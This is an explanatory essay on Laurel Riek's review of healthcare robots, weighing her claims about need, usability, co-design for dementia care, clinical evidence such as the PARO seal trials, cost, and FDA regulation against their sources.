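# Laurel Riek on healthcare robots: their promise, the barriers to their use, and overstated claims

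## The people, places and tasks that Riek thinks robots could serve

Healthcare robots help to treat, support or train people in medicine and care. They include surgical arms, powered artificial legs, hospital delivery carts and the mannequins on which nurses practise. Laurel Riek, a computer scientist, builds some of these robots and writes about which ones are worth having. According to her UC San Diego faculty profile, *Laurel D. Riek*, she is a professor of computer science and engineering with a joint appointment in emergency medicine, and directs the university's Healthcare Robotics Lab. Earlier, she spent eight years as an engineer at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, and held a chair at the University of Notre Dame.

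Riek's *Healthcare Robotics* (2017), a review article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, covers whom robots could help, where and with what tasks. It then discusses five factors that affect whether anyone should adopt them: usability and acceptability, safety and reliability, capability, clinical effectiveness and cost effectiveness. In *Jacobs School computer scientist talks about the future of health care robotics* (2017), the Jacobs School of Engineering reported that Riek wanted to put a robot in someone's home for six months and that it should adapt to the person over the course of a day as well as a week.

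### What counts as a robot

Riek defines robots as "physically embodied systems capable of enacting physical change in the world". They do this with effectors, which move either the robot itself (locomotion) or things around it (manipulation), and they typically use sensor data to make decisions. The definition includes a motorised artificial knee but not a program that only advises a doctor.

None of these uses requires a robot to act alone. In an earlier book chapter, *Robotics Technology in Mental Health Care* (2015), Riek described a scale from teleoperation, where a human operator makes every decision for the robot, to full autonomy, where the robot is entirely independent. Many of the interesting uses fall between the two. For example, a therapist working with an autistic child might let the robot run a game by itself but adjust how it gives rewards as the child progresses.

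In that chapter, she wrote that most robots in mental health care either had an operator in full control or followed a fixed program. Two years later, she wrote that most modern robots share control with a person. The second statement covers robots in general, so the difference between the two isn't evidence of a big advance in those two years.

### The case for robots in care

Riek estimates that 20% of the world's population have some difficulty with physical, cognitive or sensory functioning or with mental or behavioural health. Of these, she writes, 190 million have severe difficulty with activities of daily living, which include basic tasks such as eating, dressing and moving about, and more complex ones such as housekeeping and managing money.

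Riek cites the *World Report on Disability 2011* (2011), by WHO and the World Bank, and both of her numbers are at the top of the report's ranges. Using data for 2004, the report estimated that between 15.6% and 19.4% of people aged 15 and over lived with a disability. Between 110 and 190 million of them had significant difficulties in functioning, which is a broader category than trouble with daily tasks. Including children, about 15% of all people had a disability. The current official figure, from WHO's *Disability* (2023), is 1.3 billion people with a significant disability, or 16%. One in six is therefore a better estimate than one in five, though the need is enormous either way. *On Healthcare Robots*, a policy report from Leiden University by Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), repeated the 20% figure and cited Riek as its source.

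Her next premise is that few people want to live in a long-term care facility, and that many would rather grow old at home. Survey evidence supports her, at least for the United States. AARP, the American association for older people, reported in *Majority of Adults 50-plus Want to Age in Place* (2024) that 75% of adults aged 50 and over wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 60% of younger adults. That question did not ask whether they would want a robot there.

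Riek writes that care at home costs between $30,000 and $85,000 a year "in provider wages alone", citing a US health department page on the costs of care. But the department's figures, as they appear in the Administration for Community Living's *Costs of Care*, are prices that families pay, not wages. In 2016 a health aide cost $20.50 an hour, and a shared room in a nursing home cost $6,844 a month, or about $82,000 a year.

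Prices have since climbed. CareScout's *Calculate the cost of long-term care near you*, which draws on the company's survey of American care providers, puts the 2025 median at $80,080 a year for 44 hours a week of help at home and $129,575 for a private nursing-home room. Home care prices rose another 7.9% in the year to May 2026, according to AARP's *Sharp Rise in Home Care Prices Puts Older Adults at Risk*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a median annual wage of $34,900 for home health and personal care aides in May 2024. That is roughly $17 an hour for full-time work, about half of the $35 an hour that CareScout found families paying.

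Riek also holds that far more people need care than there are workers to provide it, though this claim is now in dispute. She says relatives and friends cannot close the gap because they have jobs and families of their own. Citing the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, she adds that healthcare jobs are the most hazardous industrial jobs in America, with the greatest number of nonfatal injuries and illnesses.

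Private employers in health care and social assistance still report more workplace injuries and illnesses than those in any other sector, but the sector is also very large, so the high count does not make care work the most dangerous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives 535,500 cases for the sector in 2025. That is a rate of 3.2 cases per 100 full-time workers, above the private-sector average of 2.3 but below agriculture (3.9) and transport and warehousing (4.4).

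Riek concludes from these premises that there is "an incredible opportunity for robotics technology to help fill care gaps". The premises show that people need help, but not that a robot can give it, or that it would do so more cheaply than another aide on better pay. She addresses part of this when she goes through the tasks, and her claims there are much less sweeping than the article's opening suggests.

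### Nine groups with a stake

A robot in a hospital or home affects people besides the one it touches. Riek names nine groups with a stake in healthcare robots and sorts them into three tiers. The examples below are hers.

| Tier | Group | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary | Direct robot users | A person with low vision detects obstacles with a smart cane |
| Primary | Clinicians | A nurse uses a robot to lift someone from a wheelchair into bed |
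| Primary | Caregivers | An adult child talks to an older parent through a telepresence robot |
| Secondary | Robot makers | A student writes sensing software for a lifting robot |
| Secondary | Environmental service workers | A hospital cleaner steers a robot that disinfects a room with ultraviolet light |
| Secondary | Health administrators | A chief medical officer reviews the evidence on a rehabilitation robot |
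| Tertiary | Policymakers | A regulator sets privacy policy for robot sensors |
| Tertiary | Insurers | An insurer studies the evidence on exoskeletons before setting reimbursement |
| Tertiary | Advocacy groups | A multiple sclerosis group lobbies Congress to fund robotic therapies |

Riek uses "direct robot user" for a person who uses a robot for help with daily living or wellness. The term covers many patients and disabled people without defining them as either. She uses "clinicians" for health professionals, from surgeons to paramedics, and "caregivers" for unpaid helpers such as relatives, neighbours and volunteers. Paid home aides have no obvious category. They presumably belong with the clinicians, although they do much of the washing and dressing on which the case for home robots depends.

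Riek includes hospital cleaners because their work prevents infection, which affects both the patient's care and the clinician's safety. Cleaners may also operate the robot themselves, as the ultraviolet example shows. They are in the second tier because they use it to clean a room, which benefits the patient only indirectly. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, who adopted the three tiers for their own work on regulation, described the second tier as people who will not use the robots directly, which overlooks cleaners who operate them.

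Insurers are even less directly involved in patient care, but they decide which services to pay for. Few people will wear an exoskeleton that no insurer covers, even if it works well and suits them. Riek focuses on the primary tier for the rest of her article, but she urges robot makers to involve the other groups in decisions when they can.

### Why the setting matters

A capable robot can still be unsuitable for the place where it is needed. Riek gives the example of a two-armed mobile robot that weighs 400 pounds (about 180 kg) and stands 5 feet 4 inches tall. It may do well in a laboratory, but it would hardly have room to turn in an 80-square-foot room in an assisted living facility, which must also hold a bed and its occupant.

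Riek lists ten kinds of care setting, with definitions from the place-of-service codes of Medicare, the US public insurance programme. Five are for longer stays: assisted living, group homes, custodial care, nursing facilities and private homes. The other five are inpatient hospitals, outpatient hospitals, psychiatric facilities, substance abuse treatment centres and hospices.

Space varies even among facilities of the same kind, because American states set most of the rules. In assisted living, Florida requires 35 square feet of living and dining space per resident, while Utah requires 100. A robot that suits a facility in one state may therefore be useless in the same kind of facility in another.

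Riek points to hundreds of studies that link the design of healthcare buildings to patient safety and to outcomes for patients and staff. A robot in a ward becomes part of that environment, and she warns that it may disrupt health as well as help it.

### Tasks for clinicians

For clinical staff, Riek begins with work that is dirty, dangerous or dull. Nurses and doctors lose a great deal of time moving materials, hunting for equipment or paperwork, and waiting for medicines or colleagues, all of which takes them away from treating patients. She considers transport and scheduling two of the best tasks for robots, which can be very good at them "given the right parameters". They could fetch supplies, remove waste and clean rooms. These jobs probably come first because carrying a load along a corridor is far easier for a robot than dressing a person.

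Riek also thinks robots could help with the harder task of moving patients. Citing NIOSH again, she reports that hospital, home health and ambulance workers suffer muscle and joint injuries at three to five times the national average when they move patients. This supports a lifting robot much better than the general claim about hazardous jobs does, because the injuries come from the task the robot would take over. As an example she cites RIBA, a nursing-care robot that Mukai and colleagues presented in 2010 and that can lift a person in its arms.

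Robots could help in infectious disease care and surgery without making their own decisions. After the Ebola outbreak that preceded Riek's article, researchers explored how clinicians could treat patients from a distance through telepresence robots, which a person steers and uses to see and speak. Robots may also let surgeons reach parts of the body that existing instruments cannot, with less cutting. Riek mentions some neurological, gastric and fetal procedures as examples.

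Riek also thinks robots could help reduce mental workload, but her examples are conjectures. A robot might anticipate a clinician's next move and fetch a medicine that will probably be needed from the pharmacy, or it might carry updates to relatives in the waiting room. To anticipate what clinicians need, the robot would need access to patients' electronic records and would have to fit well with how the unit already works.

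Robots were already being used in clinical training. Robotic patient simulators are life-sized humanoids that breathe, bleed, speak and respond to drugs, so students can practise procedures and conversation at the same time. Riek calls them the most commonly used humanoid robots in the world and reports that more than 180,000 clinicians a year train on advanced models.

Riek's own laboratory works on the faces of simulated patients. In the 2015 chapter, she describes how her team tracks the facial movements of a real patient, for instance someone with cerebral palsy, and uses the recording to move the face of a robot or an on-screen figure. The team was responding to evidence that clinicians show bias against disabled people, and hoped that practice with realistic faces would improve how clinicians deal with patients. Riek was still planning a randomised trial with nurses at the time, to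 test whether realistic expressions make a difference.

### Tasks for caregivers and direct robot users

Unpaid caregivers clearly need help, but Riek wrote that the ways robots might lighten their mental load had "yet to be fully realized". A robot might learn a caregiver's habits, fetch things before anyone asks, or take on slow chores that take time away from care.

At a 2015 workshop, people with conditions including amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles, told researchers that they most wanted "a robot to change the oil". Riek takes the phrase to mean basic physical help with dressing, eating, walking, using the toilet and housework. She adds preventing falls, which cause thousands of deaths and disabling injuries a year.

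Robots were also least able to give this help. In 2017 Riek judged that standalone machines able to do most of these tasks were "a long way from reaching the consumer market". The tasks require dexterity, good sensing, prior knowledge of the job and the ability to learn. Robots that work by themselves near people mostly move extremely slowly, partly for safety and partly because of the computing involved, and she expected this to frustrate users. Even a robot that could do the tasks might use too much power to be practical in most care settings.

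Riek expected other machines to reach people first: smart prostheses and wheelchair-mounted arms, which extend a person's reach, and exoskeletons and personal transport devices, which extend mobility. A likely reason, though she does not spell it out, is that the user provides the perception and judgment the robot lacks. Someone steering a wheelchair-mounted arm picks out the cup, decides to reach for it and stops if it starts to tip, whereas a household helper would have to do all of that alone.

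The robots that Riek found most promising in 2017 do not closely match the need she describes. That need is greatest in private homes, where people need help with washing, dressing and eating. The robots carried supplies in hospitals, trained staff or extended the body of a person who remained in control. Her argument is strong for these robots, but a general household carer was still at the research stage.

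Riek also lists cognitive and social tasks that robots could help direct robot users with. A robotic guide might help a blind person navigate, and other robots might support recovery after a stroke or brain injury, offer companionship, or teach autistic people to read emotions. She is unsure about the future of the therapeutic and companion robots, since few trials had compared them with standard treatment.

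### Inside, on and outside the body

Riek also classifies robots by their position relative to the body. Concentric tube robots work inside it. They consist of thin, pre-curved, nested tubes that bend and twist as they move through the body, and a surgeon can use them as a steerable needle or a small remote-controlled manipulator. She describes robots that work inside the body as meant primarily for direct robot users, but the term fits loosely because the surgeon steers the robot while the patient receives the procedure.

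Wearable robots include powered knee prostheses, which replace a missing joint and work in line with what remains of the leg, and exoskeletons, which run alongside an existing limb.

Robots outside the body form the broadest class, with users in all three primary groups. This class includes the hospital machines described above and telepresence robots that stand in for people who cannot easily move. Riek notes that people with severe motor impairments have used telepresence robots to fly, make coffee and give TED talks.

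## Usability, acceptability and safety: designing with patients, families and clinicians

The first of Riek's five factors is usability and acceptability. Usability is how easily people can use, modify and maintain a robot. Acceptability is whether they are willing to use it, given how it looks, how it behaves and what others infer about them from its use. Her second factor includes physical safety, which means that the robot does not hit, crush or drop anyone, and cognitive safety, which is protection from deception, manipulation and misplaced trust.

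A robot can do well on three of these counts and badly on the fourth. *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, a 2019 study from Riek's laboratory by Moharana, Panduro and colleagues, describes Amigo, a robot that two women designed for their husbands, who had dementia. It looks like a smart speaker, shows a picture of the wife and talks in her voice when she is out. Her husband can use it just by speaking, and the familiar voice makes him more likely to accept it. It stays in one place, so it is unlikely to injure him. But he may think his wife is in the room and follow instructions he would refuse from a machine.

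In 2017 Riek wrote that engineers had done a fair amount of work on physical safety, for example on collision avoidance and soft robots, but little on cognitive safety. She considers children and people with cognitive disabilities especially easy for a robot to deceive. She advises makers to match a robot's appearance to what it can do and to let people see how it makes decisions. She also recommends training people thoroughly so they learn a robot's limits and rely on it neither too much nor too little.

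### Why people give up on robots

Riek argues that people tend to abandon robots that are hard to use, and that many are hard to use because their makers didn't involve users in the design. A wheelchair-mounted arm, for example, has many joints and takes a lot of concentration to steer. Many of the people who need one have other conditions that make this exhausting. Clinicians often struggle with technology too, and a therapist who can't work a robot is unlikely to teach a patient to use it.

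Riek writes that as many as 75% of hand rehabilitation robots were never tested with end users, which made them unusable in practice and led to their abandonment. The figure comes from *Robot-assisted rehabilitation of hand function*, in which Balasubramanian, Klein and Burdet (2010) reported that researchers had carried out clinical studies with eight of 30 devices from the previous ten years. The other 22 make up 73%, so Riek's number is about right if "tested with end users" means a clinical study.

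The word "abandoned" has much weaker support. The review's abstract contains no count of abandoned devices, and a robot may lack a clinical study because it is new or because nobody has paid for one. Without a study, nobody knows whether the robot is usable. Balasubramanian and colleagues were optimistic about the devices that did have studies, because training with them reduced impairment and improved the use of the affected hand.

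The figure therefore shows that makers often hadn't tested their robots with patients, but not that this led people to abandon them. Riek also cites research on other assistive technology, which is a better place to look for evidence of abandonment because people have to own a device before they can abandon it.

### Stigma, and two remedies

People also turn down devices that work. Using a robot in public draws attention to a disability or illness, and Riek writes that people who already face stigma often avoid such devices even when using them would benefit their health. A man whose exoskeleton lets him walk to the shops may not wear it because he doesn't want his neighbours to stare. Robot makers mostly think about whether the machine does its job. Riek agrees with the design researchers Shinohara and Wobbrock that designers should also consider social accessibility, meaning how a device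 affects its user's dealings with other people.

To make robots more usable, Riek first recommends making them simpler, as Balasubramanian and colleagues had argued for therapy robots. A robot with fewer functions is easier to control and maintain, and less can go wrong. She also recommends designing for everyone involved in a person's care, an idea she takes from Forlizzi and Zimmerman's work on service design. A feeding robot might feed only one person, but a daughter may have to clean it and a therapist may have to adjust it. If either finds this too much trouble, the robot will go unused.

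Riek wants robots to be simple and also to adapt to each person and place. These goals are hard to combine because adaptation takes sensors and learning software, which make a robot more complicated. Her laboratory's work on dementia shows this difficulty.

### What dementia caregivers designed

Unpaid relatives provide about three-quarters of the care for people with dementia, but most robots for dementia had focused on the patient. Moharana and colleagues therefore asked caregivers to design robots. This is an example of co-design, in which the people who will use a robot or work beside it help to design it.

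The project took six months. The researchers first observed memory care centres, attended weekly support groups and interviewed five social workers from dementia day care centres. They then wrote scenarios for the workshops, such as stopping a relative from driving or persuading one to bathe. The social workers and a clinical psychologist checked that the scenarios would not distress anyone.

Thirteen family caregivers took part, 11 women and two men, aged 62 to 85. Ten were caring for a spouse and three for a parent. Three geriatric nursing students also joined a workshop. Working in small groups, participants chose a scenario, talked about how they coped with it and built a model robot from foam shapes. They added cards for features such as music, medication or location tracking. The groups produced ten designs.

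| Robot | Main purpose | Stage of dementia | Visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jukebox Robot | Enjoying music and dancing together | Early | Foreground |
| Amigo Robot | Redirecting the patient; caregiver's wellness | Early | Foreground |
| Answering Robot | Answering repeated questions | Middle | Foreground |
| Food Delivery Robot | Regulating what the patient eats | Middle | Foreground |
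| G.I. Joe Robot | Redirecting and distracting the patient | Middle | Foreground |
| Exercising Robot | Leading exercise | Middle or later | Foreground |
| Rosie the Robot | Counselling the caregiver | Later | Foreground |
| Monitoring Robot | Settling arguments | Later | Background |
| iCare Robot | Help with activities of daily living | Any | Foreground |
| PillPack Robot | Managing medication | Any | Background |

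Five of the ten robots dealt mainly with repetition. One participant, Linda, said her mother would ask where they were going more than twenty times in a ten-minute car ride. The Answering Robot would pick up keywords and keep replying, while other robots would change the subject. Judy proposed the Jukebox Robot. She loved dancing to a jukebox with her husband, but he could no longer work theirs without her. When Nancy's husband got angry with her, she wanted her robot, Rosie, to remind her that the cause was his dementia and not poor care.

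All the participants chose voice as a way to communicate with their robot, and more than half wanted it to use their own voice. Sandra, whose husband disliked taking his pills, wanted a robot that spoke like his doctor. Robots meant to persuade someone had humanlike bodies or faces, while those that mainly stored or displayed information looked more like appliances.

The caregivers mostly asked for relief from emotional work, unlike the people with ALS who wanted basic physical help. The nursing students proposed the only robot meant mainly to help with activities of daily living. The caregivers' situation probably explains much of this, but the workshop cards may have contributed, because they covered things like games, music and cleaning, and not lifting or dressing.

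Moharana and colleagues conclude that what caregivers wanted from a robot changed with the stage of dementia. Early on, they wanted it to stay in the background and help them interact with the person they cared for. In later stages, they wanted it in the foreground, taking over some of the interaction so that they could rest. The ten designs give this conclusion limited support. Both early-stage robots are in the foreground, and one of the two later-stage robots is in the background. The paper's table lists Rosie as a later-stage robot, but its discussion uses Rosie as an example of what caregivers wanted early on. The change in needs is plausible, but ten designs are too few to establish it.

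The study's method also limits its findings. Participants built foam models, so the study did not test whether a working Answering Robot would calm or annoy a person with dementia. The patients did not design any of the robots themselves. The caregivers who sought help from support groups were mostly white, and Latino caregivers tended to stay away from these groups.

### Robots that learn a person's preferences

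If needs change as dementia progresses, a robot has to adapt to them. The laboratory has robots for different stages. JESSIE, a tabletop robot for people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia, teaches strategies for coping with memory problems. Spoonbot is for people with late-stage dementia who have trouble eating. Spoken prompts no longer work at that stage, so the robot makes movements for the person to copy and plays their favourite music.

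Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, examined what could go wrong if such robots adapted their behaviour to each person. The first step is preference learning, in which software predicts what a person will like from their past reactions. Suppose a robot plays songs to a man with dementia and records which ones please him. A common method, k-nearest neighbours, could describe each song by numbers such as its tempo and year. It would then find the few songs already played that are most similar to a new one, and predict that he will react to it as he did to most of them.

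The second step is to adapt the robot's behaviour. This often involves reinforcement learning, where the robot tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward, such as holding the person's attention for longer. Alternatively, the robot can observe a therapist and infer the therapist's goals.

Preferences and abilities change in dementia, but most of these methods assume they stay constant. Many people with dementia become more confused and agitated late in the day (known as sundowning), and over months or years they may lose the ability to follow speech. The songs that pleased the man last spring may then no longer predict what will please him now. Developers could give more weight to recent reactions, but the robot would then have less data to learn from. This also wouldn't help with a man who is lucid at ten in the morning and distressed at five, unless the robot also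 learned his daily pattern.

Robots also have a "cold start" problem, because a new robot has no information about its user and has to experiment. A bad song suggestion from a music service is harmless, but a robot that overstimulates someone with dementia can distress them. Learning from expert caregivers and clinicians would reduce the need to experiment, but it would also take up the time the robot is supposed to save them.

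Mistakes can also come from data about people unlike the robot's users. Kubota and colleagues cite a face-analysis program that was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but much less accurate for those with it. If a robot used such a program to detect agitation, it might alert the caregiver too late, or give so many false alarms that the caregiver stopped responding.

Accurate personalisation also has risks. A robot that learns exactly what someone enjoys may become better company than their relatives, and the person may suffer when they lose it. Caregivers may trust the robot enough to leave the patient alone with it for longer. A company could also exploit the attachment, for instance by having the robot recommend the company's products to a person whose judgment is impaired. Kubota and colleagues base these warnings mostly on other scholars' concerns and on experience with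 social media. The warnings are reasons to study the robots closely, but the paper does not measure how often such harm occurs.

Consent is a problem from the start, because a robot must collect personal data before it can learn anything. A person with dementia may be able to consent directly, may have recorded their wishes in advance, or may need a relative to decide for them. Kubota and colleagues favour asking for consent repeatedly, in a form that suits the person's current stage of dementia, and treating signs of distress as a withdrawal of consent. This seems right, but it depends on the robot recognising distress, which the face-analysis program did badly.

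### When the caregiver and the patient disagree

One caregiver in the 2019 study, Kenneth, looked after a wife who had dementia, cancer and diabetes. When her stomach was upset, she wanted only popsicles, more than ten a day, and Kenneth hated to refuse her. His group's Food Delivery Robot would bring her a couple and then firmly tell her to wait until tomorrow. The robot would be the "bad guy", and Kenneth could mildly agree with it.

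The design would spare Kenneth and his wife an argument, and he clearly needed the relief. But it would do so by denying her what she asked for, and she wasn't there to comment. Two years later, Kubota and colleagues revisited the popsicles as a question about her autonomy and considered several answers.

Giving her full control of the robot would respect her wishes but could damage her health. Overriding her would protect her health, but the roboticists Sharkey and Sharkey, whom the paper cites, warn that restraining people for their own good could lead to "authoritarian robotics". The robot could also explain why she should wait, or distract her with something else she likes. Distraction is gentler, and personalisation would make it more effective, but it still restricts her choice, possibly without her noticing. Kubota and colleagues leave the question open, though they expect people to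 want a robot to put health and safety first, as human caregivers usually do.

The robot doesn't remove Kenneth's responsibility in any of these cases. Kenneth or a doctor still has to set the limit on popsicles, and the robot mainly hides who did. Hiding this may be kind to a woman who can't follow the reasons, but it is much harder to defend for someone in the early stages, who could discuss the limit and agree to it.

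*What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs* (Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the laboratory, describes design sessions with five people who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment and eight professionals who cared for older people, in the United States and Mexico. The professionals imagined robots that would keep people company, remind them to take medicine and call the family if they wandered off. The people with impairments wanted a more active partner that would teach them things and help them solve their own problems, and one of them said, "The machine shouldn't think for me".

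The group was small, with only five people, all well enough to take part in design sessions. Even so, they wanted something quite different from what others imagined for them, which is a good reason not to let caregivers or clinicians speak for patients who can still speak for themselves.

### Robots in the emergency department

In hospitals, a robot might also disturb the staff. Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues write in *Robot, Uninterrupted* that emergency workers are interrupted as often as every six minutes, and that each interruption increases the risk of error. A delivery robot that never touches anyone could therefore still harm a patient by blocking a doctor's way or breaking a nurse's concentration at the wrong moment.

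In *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this with SafeDQN, a navigation system that takes account of acuity, or how urgent a patient's condition is. The robot judges acuity from the behaviour of staff rather than from medical records, because a team gathers quickly around the bed when a patient gets worse. According to Robotics and Innovation's *Scientists developing AI navigation system for A&E robots*, the algorithm uses the number of people clustered together and how quickly and abruptly they move. It then directs the robot around these groups.

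"DQN" stands for deep Q-network, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A neural network estimates the total reward the robot can expect from each possible next move and everything that follows it. The robot takes the move with the highest estimate. It can therefore choose a longer corridor if the short one leads past a resuscitation, provided the penalty for disturbing the team is large enough.

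In simulation, SafeDQN produced safer and more efficient paths than other leading navigation systems in every case, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Helping robots find their way in crowded emergency rooms* (2021). The researchers had yet to test it on a physical robot. The result shows that the method can find good routes when crowding and movement indicate where the urgent cases are. They often do, but a ward round also draws a crowd, and a gravely ill patient may lie quietly with one nurse. A simulation can't show how often the robot would misjudge urgency in a real department, or whether staff there would notice fewer interruptions.

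Patients and staff may want different robots. Jayaraman and colleagues also asked nine health workers and two people with cancer about technology for emergency departments. The health workers were enthusiastic about a robot that would regularly check on patients' pain and offer some comfort, since they often couldn't get back to the bedside themselves. Both patients said their pain had been managed well and saw no need for such a robot. They preferred technology that would deliver supplies, help staff work efficiently or support a correct diagnosis.

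The researchers recruited nine patients over a year, but severe illness, worsening symptoms and travel for treatment kept seven from completing the study. The two who finished can't represent everyone with cancer, and people whose pain went untreated might well want the robot. Such dropout is a serious problem for co-design in acute care, because the sickest patients are the least able to take part.

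Many co-design projects are also limited to one care setting, as *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026) points out. That study brought together a much wider group for 14 weeks. In Cornell Tech's *Co-Designing Care* (2026), participants including nurses, doctors and nursing centre residents built robots alongside engineers, artists and craftspeople. A 14-week project gives people time to learn what robots can do before they decide what they want, though few patients as ill as those in the cancer study could commit to it.

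## Clinical benefit and cost: what a robot must show before it is bought

A robot can suit its users and still do nothing for their health, or cost more than it is worth. Riek therefore separates capability (whether the robot can do its job), clinical effectiveness (whether research has shown that it benefits its intended users) and cost effectiveness (what it is worth to those involved relative to its full cost, including the extra work it creates).

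People easily confuse a robot's capability with its clinical benefit or value for money, because evidence of capability is the easiest to collect. For example, Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, cite a pilot of Moxi, a hospital delivery robot that had travelled 298 miles. The distance shows that Moxi can find its way around a hospital, but not whether patients got better care or whether the hospital would have gained more by hiring another porter.

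A capable robot is hard to build. Riek writes that vision software that does well on still images performs poorly when the camera and the people are both moving, the room is cluttered and objects block the sensors, all of which is normal on a ward. Because care settings vary so much, she recommends trials at several institutions. She also wants patients, caregivers and clinicians to be able to reprogram a robot without its maker present.

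### Choosing the right comparison

Riek calls for testing whether robots benefit patients through comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments, devices or ways of delivering care. Researchers can run new trials or combine existing ones in a systematic review. She also passes on Begum and colleagues' advice to use the benchmarks that clinicians already apply in the same area of care.

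Riek argues that comparing a robot with no robot is not enough, particularly for robots that offer cognitive support, because a robot's form can affect the outcome. Suppose a care home gives some residents a furry robot and gives the others nothing. If the residents with the robot cheer up, the cause could be the way it responds to them, its soft fur, or the novelty of a visitor bringing something to hold. Riek recommends comparing a robot that moves with one that doesn't.

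PARO, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby harp seal, is a good test of Riek's point. It responds to people by moving its tail and flippers, opening and closing its eyes, and making seal sounds. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared PARO with an identical seal with its robotic features disabled, and with usual care.

The trial included 415 residents with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia. The researchers randomised whole facilities because residents of the same home might have handled each other's seals. Nine facilities used PARO (138 residents), ten used the switched-off seal (140) and nine continued their usual care (137). Residents with a seal had it for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. An assistant introduced it with the same short script each time and then left, so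 that any benefit would come from the seal and not from the assistant.

Trained coders measured engagement, mood and agitation from videos. Care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire. The effect sizes below give the difference between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much residents' scores vary. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome | PARO against usual care | PARO against PARO switched off |
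| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at the seal | Not applicable | 0.61 more |
| Positive talk involving the seal | Not applicable | 0.29 more |
| Pleasure | 0.20 more | No significant difference |
| Neutral expression | 0.18 less | No significant difference |
| Agitation, from video | 0.12 less | No significant difference |
| Agitation, rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

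If Moyle and colleagues had compared PARO only with usual care, they could have reported that the robot made people happier and calmer. That would have been premature, because the working robot's only clear advantage over a switched-off one was that residents looked at it and talked more. This may be worth having, since many of them otherwise spent the afternoon sitting, wandering or asleep, but it isn't the relief from agitation that a care home might expect when it buys the robot.

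However, the trial doesn't rule out an effect of movement on mood. The switched-off seal did not significantly beat usual care on pleasure or agitation either, so the working robot may have had a small advantage that the trial could not detect. Each coder also worked on only one group, so a difference between coders could look like a difference between groups, although the coders agreed closely when the researchers checked. The staff questionnaire was weaker still, because many staff left it unfinished.

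Much of the pleasure seems to have come from novelty. PARO's advantage over usual care was 0.78 in the first week, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. It had disappeared by week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended. Residents with PARO also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. In the videos, a few residents got angry because, for instance, the seal interrupted them or someone took it away.

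Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that PARO should not be a substitute for time with staff. But their "plush toy" was a real PARO with its electronics disabled. It had the same weight and fur, so an ordinary toy might not work as well.

### What the newer reviews add

Riek had few trials to draw on in 2017, but there are now many more. Kim and Jeon, in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, searched for trials up to April 2026 and included 34 randomised studies of social and companion robots, though several report on the same participants. They combined results for seven outcomes, including depression and cognitive function.

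Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include agitation, anxiety and delusions, improved significantly, with an average effect of 0.44 across six studies (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). This result is fragile, because it lost significance in five of the six cases when Kim and Jeon left out one study at a time. Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.42 to 1.30, so the next care home to buy a robot might see a large improvement or a moderate worsening.

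The four studies that measured agitation all used PARO, and their average effect was 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71). Even this average doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's movement, because Kim and Jeon used the Australian trial's comparison of PARO with usual care, not its comparison with a switched-off PARO. In another of the four studies, Petersen and colleagues contradict themselves about whether anxiety and depression scores rose or fell. Without that study, the average drops to 0.23.

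Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support the routine use of care robots. Reviews that count favourable studies give a better impression of PARO. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, for instance, lists seven PARO studies with significant effects on well-being. Kim and Jeon's conclusion is more reliable, because a count gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large trial.

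Kim and Jeon do see a possible use for PARO with people who have moderate to severe dementia, in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes led by trained staff two or three times a week. This matters for Riek's hope that robots could fill gaps in care, because a robot that works only with a member of staff beside it needs staff time, which care homes lack. It might still be a good treatment, but the home would have to include staff time in its cost.

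### What US regulation does and doesn't show

According to Riek, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve robots that go inside the body, and many that people wear, before companies can sell them, and it typically wants strong evidence of safety and effectiveness. Robots outside the body can typically avoid this review if they fit an existing category, so a buyer cannot assume that a regulator has checked whether they work. Riek's example is PARO, which she says is classified by the FDA as a neurological therapeutic device "and thus is exempt from premarket review".

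The exemption doesn't follow from that classification. "Neurological therapeutic devices" is a broad heading in the government's online edition of the rules (eCFR, *Title 21*) that also covers aneurysm clips, implanted spinal cord stimulators and electroconvulsive therapy machines. The government's device database lists PARO in a much narrower category, as a biofeedback device (AccessGUDID, *DEVICE*, 2020).

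The rule for that category, in Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5050*, describes an instrument that shows patients a signal from their own body, such as muscle activity, so they can learn to control it. PARO, a robotic seal that coos when stroked, does not fit this description well. The rule puts biofeedback devices in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. It exempts them from premarket notification only if they run on batteries, require a prescription and are for relaxation training and muscle re-education. PARO's listed uses go well beyond these purposes and include pain, depression, aggression, wandering and the rehabilitation of speech and swallowing.

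Riek's claim that PARO is exempt is doubtful. *FDA Registration*, an unofficial copy of the agency's registration data, marks PARO as "not exempt". AccessGUDID lists its premarket submission number as "not available/not released", which leaves open whether the maker ever filed a submission.

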